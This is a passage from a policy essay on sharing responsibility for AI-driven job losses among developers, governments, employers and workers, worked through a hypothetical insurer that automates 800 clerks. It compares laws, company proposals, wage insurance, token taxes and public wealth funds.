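"Catastrophic" included any financial loss above $100 billion, so the 11% is not necessarily a forecast of economic collapse. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would together lose that much in a year without work, and that this could happen while society as a whole was flourishing. The 11% is therefore compatible with unemployment well below the 10% to 20% that Amodei warned of. The 800 clerks in the example would lose $40 million over the same period,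 which counts as "substantial", two levels below catastrophic.

The experts' comments on this risk show that responsibility can fall on different parties depending on the grounds used to assign it. One expert wrote that a company that supplies automation has no duty to deal with the jobs lost, just as makers of solar cells are not responsible for coal miners. The expert assigned that duty to the adopter, which for chatbots is the call centre that decides whether to dismiss or retrain its staff. For the miners, the expert named mine owners, unions or governments. By this reasoning, the insurer, not the developer, would be responsible for the clerks. But the comparison with solar cells is less convincing if the developer designs its agents to replace claims staff and prices them by the wages they save.

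Another panellist thought the companies that supply computing power were highly responsible. Drawing on experience at a start-up, the panellist said that cloud providers favour large existing clients when allocating scarce chips, which makes it harder for small firms in education or biotechnology to build beneficial uses of AI. By that argument, a cloud company would bear responsibility in the town even if it had never dealt with the insurer's staff. Its responsibility would come from its power to shape which kinds of AI succeed, whereas the argument about solar cells is based on who decides to cut jobs.

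### How much the ratings can settle

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (having the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (contributing to the harm). Experts gave a single rating covering all three, so a 4 for an insurer might mean that it ought to act, that it could easily act, or that it was largely to blame. The study cites Hart, whose example of a ship's captain shows why these meanings should be kept separate.

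Capability and causal influence correspond to two of the five grounds. The grounds are supposed to establish obligation, so including obligation in the rating partly assumes the answer. The experts did not rate profit, public mandate or special relations separately, though they may have had them in mind. An employer could therefore owe its staff more than its rating suggests, and the ratings cannot show which ground led the experts to rate developers so highly.

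The question was also about addressing risks, which is narrower than preparing society. The study describes governance actors as bodies that make or enforce rules for AI, which fits a regulator better than an unemployment office. Schools, unions and charities have no category of their own. A college that buys tutoring software would count as a deployer, but one that retrains the clerks would be hard to place. High ratings for developers and governments are good evidence that experts want those two groups to make AI safer, but much weaker evidence about who should fund or teach an evening bookkeeping course.

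Among panellists who gave their type of organisation, about 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Most were assigning the work of preparation to somebody else, which may have made them more impartial than developers would have been about themselves, or less aware of what developers and governments can do.

Even a more representative panel could not settle the moral question of who should be responsible for preparation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that better evidence could in principle resolve disagreements about who is vulnerable, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. AI experts can help judge whether a developer can foresee that its agents will replace claims staff, but their expertise gives them no special authority on how taxpayers, shareholders and policyholders should divide the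 cost.

### What the public thinks

In a democracy, the public's view counts in its own right because voters decide what governments may tax and spend. In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked Americans who should look after workers displaced by machines. They were almost evenly divided between those who said the government should be obliged to help, even if that meant much higher taxes, and those who said individuals should be responsible for their own finances. Most Democrats chose the government, while most Republicans chose the individual. The poll is too old to show what Americans think after several years of ChatGPT, but Pew asked directly about the choice that the Delphi study leaves out.

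In a more recent Pew survey, published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The experts gave most of the responsibility to these two groups. The survey suggests that a plan that depends entirely on either one would start with little public confidence. It does not contradict the experts, because people can believe that an institution has a duty and still doubt that it will perform it.

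### What governments have done so far

Governments have done more to teach people about AI than to protect them from its effects. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed national policies in 135 countries and jurisdictions from November 2023 to September 2025. AI literacy was the strongest area, and 106 of them were active in it. Only 39 protected workers, and 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. Fewer than one in five governments required disclosure of the AI systems they used themselves.

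Even where a policy framework was active, researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. The average country scored about 35 out of 100 on a measure of how far governments' commitments reach in practice.

In a foreword to the Index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, attributes part of the imbalance to funders and campaigners like himself. He thinks they prefer literacy campaigns because these are "measurable, fundable, and less contested" than work that holds powerful institutions to account. For example, the insurer would oppose a law that gave the clerks a say in how it used its agents, but nobody would object to a course on AI.

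This shifts part of the burden onto individuals. If a government offers AI courses and does nothing else, the clerk has to find the time, choose the right course and live on her savings, while the companies that caused the change or gained from it carry on as before. This reverses the Delphi ratings, in which the people most exposed to AI's effects were rated least responsible for addressing them.

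The counts alone do not prove that governments intend this. Training is quicker to organise than an independent regulator, so it is likely to come first. A tally of AI policies may also underrepresent general laws on dismissal or unemployment benefits, which would protect the clerks even if the laws did not mention AI. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme adds in another foreword that weak implementation in poorer countries often reflects a lack of money, staff and bargaining power with technology suppliers.

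### Why individuals and local bodies must still adapt

The best reply to the experts is that developers and national governments cannot do some of the work. Even if a developer pays for a course, the clerk has to take it herself, and she knows whether she could move to another city or would rather train as a nurse. The local college may know that a hospital twenty miles away is short of billing staff, while a national ministry probably doesn't. National help may also come late or not at all, so a clerk who expects the insurer to automate would be wise to start looking at other options, whoever should have helped her.

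People can share responsibility for change without being to blame for the harm, as Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She held that even the victims of an unjust social process have some responsibility to help change it, since they have a particular interest in doing so. The clerks could organise, ask the insurer for its plans and press the council to act. Their knowledge of the work would also improve any retraining scheme. Young did not think this relieved more powerful actors of their own, often greater, responsibilities.

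Even if the clerk must retrain, someone else could pay for it. If a year's course costs $15,000 and she gives up a $50,000 salary to take it, the total is $65,000, or nearly sixteen months of her pay. For all 800 clerks the total is $52 million, and the insurer would gain that much from automation in under twenty months. A government could instead pay the bill or split it with the insurer, while the clerks choose their courses and the college teaches them.

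Uncertain timelines strengthen the case for sharing the cost. If the clerk leaves her job in 2027 because a developer says AI will be able to do it by 2028, but the insurer doesn't automate until 2034, she gives up seven years in a job she could have kept. If she stays and the forecast proves right, she may have to compete with hundreds of former colleagues for the same few openings. She can make this kind of choice only once or twice in her career, and her household bears most of the loss if she is wrong. A government can support people who make different choices and adjust its support as better evidence comes in.

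## What should developers do, and what can only governments do?

A developer could offer to pay for the clerks' retraining, but it can't make its rivals contribute or force the insurer to reveal which jobs it plans to cut. Only governments can do those things, and only they can tax, run national benefits, use emergency powers and make treaties. But developers can act before a law passes. They can test their models, release them in stages, warn of new abilities, share data on how customers use the models, and contribute to the costs.

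### What the law required in late 2026

The EU's AI Act turns several of these choices into duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, restricting a model, or fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

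US states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties in January 2027. In June 2026, Amodei was still asking for a federal power to block dangerous models. Within weeks, the federal government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials can evidently influence a release without a general law that gives them that power.

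The UK relies mainly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, so a developer could refuse. China requires a security assessment of public AI services that could sway opinion, and it requires labels on AI-generated content. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents these rules as a way to reduce AI's risks, though the rules deal with content much more than with jobs.

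| Function | US | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Mostly voluntary; California makes large developers publish and follow a safety plan | Compulsory for the most capable models | Voluntary, through the AI Security Institute | Compulsory security assessment for many public services |
| Reporting incidents | Compulsory in California, and soon in New York | Compulsory for the most capable models | No general duty on AI developers | Compulsory for serious cybersecurity incidents |
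| Stopping a model | No general federal power when Amodei proposed one in June | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under a 2004 law | Regulators can suspend a service |
| Supporting the unemployed | State-run insurance with widely varying benefits | National systems, plus an EU fund for large layoffs | National benefits | Insurance for up to 24 months, depending on contributions |

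None of the AI laws used for this table requires developers to publish their effect on employment or pay towards the cost of lost jobs. Anthropic publishes an index of how people in different occupations use Claude, but it could stop at any time. Developers also largely decide for themselves whether to release a model in stages. OpenAI, for example, limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

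Early warnings about jobs would be especially useful, and developers could start giving them now. If a developer found in testing that its agents could process insurance claims, it could tell the labour department in confidence before telling customers. Officials would then have some months to ask insurers about their plans and check whether local colleges had places. A developer might fear that rivals would learn of its progress, or that investors would hear about a product before it was ready. A law requiring the same report from every developer would remove the worry about rivals and, if the reports stayed confidential, most of the worry about investors.

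International agreements are the least developed part of preparing for advanced AI. The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments, but neither can bind a country. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a much more ambitious scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which the US and China limit computing power through tradable permits and verify each other's compliance. Selling the permits would also raise money for welfare. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought warns that if such a deal held back AI methods while computing power kept growing, its collapse could lead to far faster progress than if there had been no deal.

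### OpenAI's twenty ideas

In April 2026, OpenAI published its proposals for the wider economy in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. It describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory", a starting point that others can change or reject. The table shows who would carry out and who would pay for each of the main proposals. Where OpenAI's summary doesn't specify who would pay, the table gives the most likely payer.

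| Proposal | Who would act | Who would pay | What it would require of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Congress and AI companies | AI companies in part | A contribution still to be negotiated |
| Higher taxes on capital and AI-driven gains | Congress | Investors and companies | Paying more tax |
| Safety nets that expand automatically | Congress and benefit agencies | Taxpayers | Nothing beyond its taxes |
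| Shorter weeks or better benefits from AI's productivity gains | Employers and unions | Employers | Whatever it agreed with its own staff |
| A "right to AI", with affordable access for everyone | Governments and AI companies | Probably taxpayers and AI companies | Cheap access, which would also bring it users |
| Faster expansion of the electricity grid | Governments, utilities and investors | Data centres would "pay their own way" | Meeting its own energy costs |
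| Audits of the most capable models | Government and independent auditors | Probably developers | Opening its models to inspection |
| Reporting of failures and near misses | Developers and public authorities | Developers | Disclosing its own mistakes |

The safety proposals require more of OpenAI than most of the economic ones do. The main exception is OpenAI's suggestion to raise taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income, or on "sustained AI-driven returns" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Any of these could cost the company or its investors a great deal, though OpenAI left the rates to Congress.

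OpenAI made modest commitments in April. It promised to collect feedback, hold discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and support research with grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing grant candidates. This money pays for studying the ideas, and a $100,000 grant wouldn't cover retraining and lost pay for two of the town's clerks. OpenAI had recently raised $110 billion from private investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

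### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic went further in June. Besides the measures it ties to the unemployment rate, it wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to report how customers deploy their models and what happens to the workforce. It also wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy sector by sector and test whether institutions could withstand a shock. The proposed unit is modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers, which the US created in the 1940s to help manage the transition from war to peace.

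Anthropic's largest concession is that its rules for slowing job displacement, which it would support at around 10% unemployment, would have to apply to every firm, because any firm that slowed down alone would lose business to those that didn't. This is a fair description of the competition, but it also means that Anthropic promises no restraint of its own until a government restrains everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.3% when the framework appeared, far below 10%.

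Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but doesn't say what that share is. Alongside the framework, it pledged $200 million for policy research and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. At $65,000 each for a course and a year's lost pay, the full $350 million would help about 5,400 displaced clerks. Windfall Trust concludes that the government would pay most of the bill for automation. It also notes that Anthropic has not promised the public any of its stock, and suggests that giving some away when the company lists on the stock market would show whether the framework was a real commitment or "cheap talk".

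Anthropic is also cautious about when to tax AI. An earlier list of ideas, which it published without endorsing, mentioned automation taxes for a scenario of moderate job losses. The June framework lists levies on AI use only for a scenario where unemployment exceeds historical peaks, as one of several sources of revenue that the company is "not yet ready to advocate". Amodei similarly said a basic income paid for by "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

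Who benefits from the proposed investment accounts would depend on how the accounts get shares in AI companies. The US government's accounts for children can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold stakes in AI companies. If the companies donated the shares, they would be sharing their gains with the public. If the accounts had to buy the shares with taxpayers' money, Anthropic would gain millions of new buyers just as it was preparing to go public.

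### Do these papers pass the duty to the state?

Critics of OpenAI's paper objected less to its ideas than to how little the company was doing to bring them about. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote that such large changes would not happen without a hard political fight and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He would rather the industry spent its lobbying money on getting the policies passed. In the same article, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the proposals for audits and incident reporting, but noted that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that had attacked Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. That law requires developers to report safety incidents, which is one of OpenAI's twenty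 ideas.

The former European Commission director Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, compares OpenAI's words with its lobbying at greater length. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harms. The governor vetoed the bill. Nemitz also cites an investigation by two lobbying watchdogs, which found that OpenAI and four other technology companies helped weaken the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI compares its plans to the New Deal, but Nemitz replies that the New Deal placed binding obligations on companies, after workers had fought for them.

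Nemitz also suspects that audits would protect OpenAI from competition. An audit limited to the most capable models would initially apply to OpenAI and a few rivals, so it would hardly burden small firms, but it could still keep newcomers out. If an audit cost $5 million, OpenAI could easily pay, while a start-up training its first such model might have to find another investor. Publicly funding a newcomer's first audit would answer most of this objection without exempting its model from inspection.

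Some of the ideas would also enlarge OpenAI's market. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, places OpenAI's paper in the context of growing competition and a coming stock market listing. The "right to AI" best fits the word "policymercial", because a government that treated AI as essential infrastructure would probably have to buy a lot of what OpenAI sells.

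The reply is that somebody has to propose something. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, says that America's politicians left a vacuum and that OpenAI's plan is more comprehensive than anything they had produced. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that governments are behind because most still treat AI as a technology problem when it is changing the structure of the economy. She also called OpenAI "the most interested party" and said it shouldn't be the one to end the conversation it started. Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI, had heard most of the ideas there in 2023 and 2024. She said a mechanism for carrying them out was missing. Politicians share that weakness. The research organisation Brookings notes that campaign platforms often offer only broad sketches, whereas governing requires detailed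 proposals.

Developers are right to leave taxes and benefits to the state, because only the state can set them. But they can change their own lobbying without waiting for a government to act. A company that wants incident reporting can support a law that requires it, or at least stop paying for attacks on the law's sponsor.

### Three ways to pay for displacement

Most plans for workers combine several kinds of measure. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts them into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Judging by the names, a brake slows job losses, a steer changes how companies use AI, a buffer cushions lost income, and a shift moves people into other work or moves some of AI's gains to the public. Anthropic's rules for 10% unemployment would be a brake, and its tax credits for employers who retain staff a steer. Of the three funding options described here, transition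 insurance is a buffer, a public wealth fund is a shift, and a tax on tokens could be a weak brake that pays for a shift.

Equitable Growth's five planks add a test of whether a measure can help workers today. In a separate analysis of social insurance, the organisation includes new and returning entrants to the labour market, along with the unemployed and underemployed, among those who need to be able to search for work or retrain. This standard is demanding because the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is weak hiring of young people, and someone who has never had a job has no lost wages to insure.

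**Transition insurance.** Insurance spreads the cost of losing a job over everyone who might lose one. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* applies this approach to disruption from AI. When the worry was offshoring, Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) proposed federal wage insurance as part of a stronger safety net for workers facing economic shifts "of whatever form".

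Wage insurance is one example of such a scheme. Suppose a clerk who earned $50,000 finds a job that pays $35,000, and the insurance covers half the difference, or $7,500 a year, for two years. If a million people a year qualified for similar payments, the scheme would cost $15 billion a year once it was fully running, or about $94 for each of some 160 million American workers. With ten million new claimants a year, it would cost about $940 per worker. These figures are illustrative and leave out administration, but they show that the cost depends mainly on how many people AI displaces.

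The cost could be lower if the payments led people to return to work sooner, because the government would save on unemployment benefits and collect more income tax. Anthropic cites American evidence that these gains can cover the whole cost, but also less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. A payment for accepting lower wages may also push people into jobs that waste their skills, and it can help low-paying employers fill vacancies.

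The scheme would not cover some workers. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that many freelancers don't pay into existing social insurance and can't expect benefits from it. It adds that caps on employers' contributions can let companies with many layoffs pay less than they cost the system. Removing the caps would make the town's insurer pay more, though it might also make companies slower to hire.

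Insurance works best when only a minority of people claim at once. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, claims would rise while the number of workers paying premiums fell. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, therefore proposes two tiers of support. The first extends unemployment benefits and adds retraining and wage insurance for people displaced by AI. The second, for large and lasting joblessness, guarantees an income and puts less emphasis on finding work.

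In August 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI services, whichever produces more money. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and developers commonly charge by the token. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the rates would be 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise as unemployment increases. The money would fund jobs in fields such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

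A company with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion would owe $300 million, because 3% of the revenue is more than 2% of the token value. It would owe the token tax instead if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which might happen if it gave much of its service away.

In the town, the insurer pays the developer $8 million a year, so the tax would raise $240,000, or $300 for each dismissed clerk. Even if the developer passed the whole tax on to the insurer, it would take less than 1% of the $32 million the insurer gains by automating, so it would do little to slow automation. It would also replace little of the revenue governments lose. Social Security and Medicare taxes take 15.3% of most American wages, counting both the employer's and the worker's share, or about $6.1 million a year on the clerks' pay.

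A national 3% tax on the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July would raise $3 billion a year. If unemployment rose to 10%, that would provide $300 a year for each of the about ten million people put out of work. A higher tax rate and growing revenue would increase this amount, but the tax would have to raise many times more to support that many people.

Its supporters argue that taxing AI at least makes the tax system less lopsided. Bill Gates, who favours taxing tokens and robots, says the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". The head of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax. OpenAI and Anthropic did not tell Osmonbekov whether they supported the bill or similar taxes.

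One objection to a token tax is that tokens measure displaced work poorly. Windfall Trust notes that coding agents use more tokens per request than chatbots do, and that using more tokens doesn't mean finishing more work. A hospital that uses AI to find tumours would pay the tax even if it dismissed nobody. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging the tax at the point of sale, which could catch foreign developers that sell to Americans. But companies might still avoid the tax by running free models on their own computers, because they would buy no tokens.

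**A public wealth fund** would give the public a share of AI companies' profits, and perhaps of their growth, without the government having to identify who lost a job to AI. The usual model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. Alaska's oil money came largely from state land, but AI companies' shares belong to private owners, so a government would have to tax them, buy them or persuade the owners to give them up.

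The proposals differ widely in size. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). Altman had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months, and in July he was reported to want OpenAI and the other leading American developers to give 5% each. OpenAI's share would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. Gardels recalls an earlier, larger proposal from Altman to tax big companies 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, which would match the one-time 5% within two years.

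Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Paying that to about 340 million people would require a return of roughly 5%. But $7 trillion is more than 16 times the value of half of OpenAI in March, so the estimate must include much larger companies or assume very high share prices. On the same assumptions, a 5% contribution instead of 50% would pay $100 a year. If only OpenAI contributed 5%, the dividend would be about $6. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

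Applying the plans to the town of 20,000, where the clerks lost $40 million a year in wages, shows who would benefit.

| Plan | Money a year | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | $6 million for two years, if all 800 clerks found work at $35,000 | Clerks who found lower-paid jobs |
| Token tax bill, at the starting rate | $240,000 from the insurer's spending on AI | Job programmes, perhaps elsewhere |
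| Altman's 5% from OpenAI alone | About $125,000 | Every resident |
| Altman's 5% from all leading developers | About $2 million | Every resident |
| Sanders's 50% | About $20 million | Every resident |

Sanders's fund would bring the most money into the town and help the café owner and the unemployed graduate as well as the clerks. But each clerk would receive only $1,000 towards a loss of $50,000. A wealth fund therefore cannot replace insurance in the first years after a layoff, though a large one could matter more if work became permanently scarce.

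The shares might also be worth much less than they seem. Prospect describes money circulating among AI companies. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia invested in OpenAI, which committed to spending the money on Nvidia's chips. If such deals have inflated share prices, a government might get little for the shares it accepted. Even if AI succeeds, competition could pass most of the gains to customers, as it might with the insurer's 400,000 policyholders, and leave AI companies with modest profits. A fund that invested in the whole economy would be safer, which is one reason OpenAI's version would also buy shares in firms that adopt AI.

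The public seems willing to take the risk. Schena (2026) reports that in a June survey, about seven in ten Americans thought the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to such a fund. Their answers might change if the question mentioned the possible losses or the legal challenge that would almost certainly follow.

### Can governments do their part?

Governments are better able to test AI models than to help people who lose work to them. The UK built its AI Security Institute from a taskforce it set up in 2023 with £100 million, and the institute now tests leading models before their release. This suggests that a government can hire the necessary experts when it decides to. Helping displaced workers takes far more staff, to process claims, advise jobseekers and run courses in thousands of towns.

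In the US, the Trump administration has cut federal programmes that teach workers new skills, according to Darrell West of Brookings, quoted in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026). The states' outdated unemployment insurance systems contributed to billions of dollars in improper payments during the pandemic. Third Way wants a national system with a guaranteed minimum benefit, because support now varies widely from state to state. A token tax could pay for this, but Congress would still have to design the system and agencies would have to run it.

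Another weakness is the lack of data on how AI affects jobs. Osmonbekov describes several bills that would help. One would require large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, another would order a study of the jobs AI has created, eliminated or changed, and a third, bipartisan bill would improve federal tracking and occupational forecasts. Only a law can make unwilling companies provide such data.

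Yet a legal duty to disclose may achieve little if nobody enforces it. Nemitz gives the example of an EU rule that requires operators to report their data centres' energy use. In the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google submitted blank forms or no data, citing business confidentiality. Industry lobbying had also secured a provision that keeps figures for individual data centres from the public. A disclosure law on AI's effects on jobs would need to penalise blank forms and let independent researchers see the data, even if competitors could not.

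### When help creates dependence

Until governments have better data, they will rely on what developers choose to measure, which can be misleading even if every figure is correct. In an OpenAI analysis that Windfall Trust summarises, 98% of the company's employees had used its coding agent in the past month, compared with 17% of users in other organisations and 1% of individual users. OpenAI treats its staff as a preview of how AI will spread, but they have unlimited tokens, advice from the people who built the agent, and probably more enthusiasm than most workers. A labour department that assumed every office would adopt AI as OpenAI has would probably expect job losses too soon.

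Money can create a stronger dependence. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether it limits the company's models. If blocking a dangerous model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the government's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. Washington had delayed GPT-5.6 only days before the offer of a stake became public.

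The LPE Project, whose proposal for an equity tax Sanders adopted, wants public ownership to give the public a voice inside AI companies as well as revenue. A public shareholder could press for slower releases or better safeguards, but it could also come to want the dividends, as governments that own oil companies often do. Keeping the fund separate from the agency that approves models would reduce this conflict of interest, and spreading the fund's investments across many companies would reduce it further. Elected officials would still face pressure if voters' yearly payments depended on AI companies' profits.

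Taxes are a safer source of funding than gifts because a developer can withdraw a research grant after an unwelcome finding, or let a pledge lapse when its priorities change, but has to keep paying a tax until the legislature repeals it. Developers' expertise is harder to replace than their money, since much of what a regulator needs to know comes from inside the companies it regulates. The regulator can at least require the same information from all of them, pay its own experts to check it, and leave the final decision to people whose salaries and research budgets don't come from the industry.

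## What can be expected of employers and workers?

An employer has more control over a layoff than any developer or government because it chooses which tasks to give to AI, how quickly, how much warning to give staff and who gets the savings. The insurer in the town example could have made each of these choices differently when it replaced 800 of its 1,200 claims clerks with AI agents and gained $32 million a year.

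### What employers control

If the agents handled routine claims well and disputed ones badly, the insurer could keep more clerks for the disputes, at $50,000 a year each. It could also cut staff more slowly. If a fifth of the clerks left voluntarily each year and the insurer didn't replace them, it would have about 400 after five years without dismissing anyone. That would cost roughly $80 million in extra wages, about half of what the insurer would gain from immediate layoffs over the same period. It would also protect existing clerks but hurt students training for the job, since the insurer would hire nobody for five years. The weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations may be partly due to employers cutting staff this way.

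The savings can go to staff, customers or shareholders. If the remaining 400 clerks worked four days a week at full pay, the insurer would need 500, so it would keep 100 more jobs at a cost of $5 million a year. Retraining all 800 dismissed clerks would cost $52 million once, including a year's lost pay. Passing the savings on through lower premiums would use up the whole $32 million every year. An employer with little competition can choose freely among these uses, but one with strong rivals may have to cut prices.

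### Legal duties

Few laws restrict an employer's decision to automate. They mostly govern how it dismisses people.

| Place | Warning of mass layoffs | Duty to consult staff | Duty to report AI as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | 60 days, for employers with 100 or more staff | Only where staff have a union | None, though a bill is pending |
| California | 60 days, for workplaces with 75 or more staff | As in federal law | Yes, under a law signed in September 2026 |
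| New York | 90 days, for employers with 50 or more staff | As in federal law | A box to tick on the notice |
| Connecticut | As in federal law | As in federal law | Yes, since October 2026 |
| EU | Usually at least 30 days after telling the authorities | Yes | Employers must give reasons, but no rule singles out AI |
| UK | 30 or 45 days, depending on the number of jobs | Yes | None |

Under the EU's rules on collective redundancies, an employer must consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid dismissals or soften their effects, for example through retraining. It must try to reach agreement but doesn't have to succeed. A unionized American employer must generally bargain over the effects of a layoff, though often not over the decision itself.

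California's new law requires the most detail about AI. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then state how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, which functions the technology will take over and what type of technology it is. The text gives no start date. California laws without one usually take effect the following January 1, but *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027.

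Legislators removed the bill's stronger provisions. Earlier versions, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice and given displaced workers at larger companies the first chance at other jobs there. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. That requirement would have been the most informative, because AI seems so far to affect hiring more than dismissals. The final law only requires a state report on hiring by January 2028.

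New York's experience suggests that employers will disclose little. Giella reports that no layoff notice there has cited AI, though an earlier count found one. Yet employers nationwide had publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts by the end of November. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". California's definition is clearer, but managers could still disagree in good faith about what counts as a "substantial" part. The law also leaves existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), so an employer that gave notice on time but left out AI would probably risk little.

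*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes another new California law, which forbids employers to rely solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. The law protects a clerk from being dismissed solely because of a faulty AI performance score, but it doesn't protect her if a manager decides to replace her with software.

### The EU's duty to teach staff about AI

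The EU requires employers that use AI to teach their staff about it, and has kept this duty on companies despite an attempt to move it to public authorities. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the people who operate it for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. The Council, which represents national governments, also wanted a voluntary approach. Negotiators rejected the voluntary approach, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

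The final amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together. Companies must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawyers call this an obligation of means, because a company complies by making a suitable effort. The Commission and the member states must help companies, for instance with practical examples.

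Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that companies don't need certificates, standard courses or a special AI officer. It advises them to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

If the insurer were in the EU, it would have to teach its 400 remaining clerks to use the agents and understand their risks. It would owe the 800 dismissed clerks nothing under Article 4, because they would no longer be operating AI for the company. The duty therefore guards against careless use of AI, and only incidentally prepares workers for job loss. The AI Act does allow member states to pass laws that protect workers better, and unions and employers to agree on better terms.

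### What employers owe beyond the law

Sixty days may be long enough to find another job, but not to train for a different occupation. The insurer would have known of its plans much earlier, while testing the agents, and its clerks depended on it more than on anyone else. It therefore had a moral duty to tell them once it was seriously considering the change, even if the date was uncertain. If it feared that its best staff would leave first, it could offer a bonus to those who stayed until an agreed date. A bonus of $5,000 for each of the 800 clerks would cost $4 million, an eighth of the insurer's first-year gain.

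Employers should also have evidence that AI can do a job before they dismiss the person doing it. In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The employees' union challenged the decision before the national workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts, admitting that the jobs were not redundant.

How much an employer should pay depends partly on how much it gains. The insurer could afford to retrain its clerks. But a shop that saves $6,000 a year by using AI to keep its accounts cannot reasonably owe its part-time bookkeeper $65,000 for retraining, so most of that money would have to come from public funds.

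### Why employers train too little

Even a well-meaning employer may refuse to pay for training that is worth its cost. Suppose a $15,000 course makes an insurance clerk worth $9,000 a year more to any employer. To keep her, her employer has to raise her pay by $4,000 a year, which leaves it $5,000 a year. It recovers its money in three years if nobody leaves. If a quarter of the trained staff leave each year, it takes about five years, and by then AI may also be able to do the job she trained for. But the clerk and her employers together gain the full $9,000 a year, so for them as a group the course pays for itself in less than two years. The economist Gary Becker concluded in *Human Capital* (1964) that in a competitive market, workers would have to pay for skills they could use anywhere.

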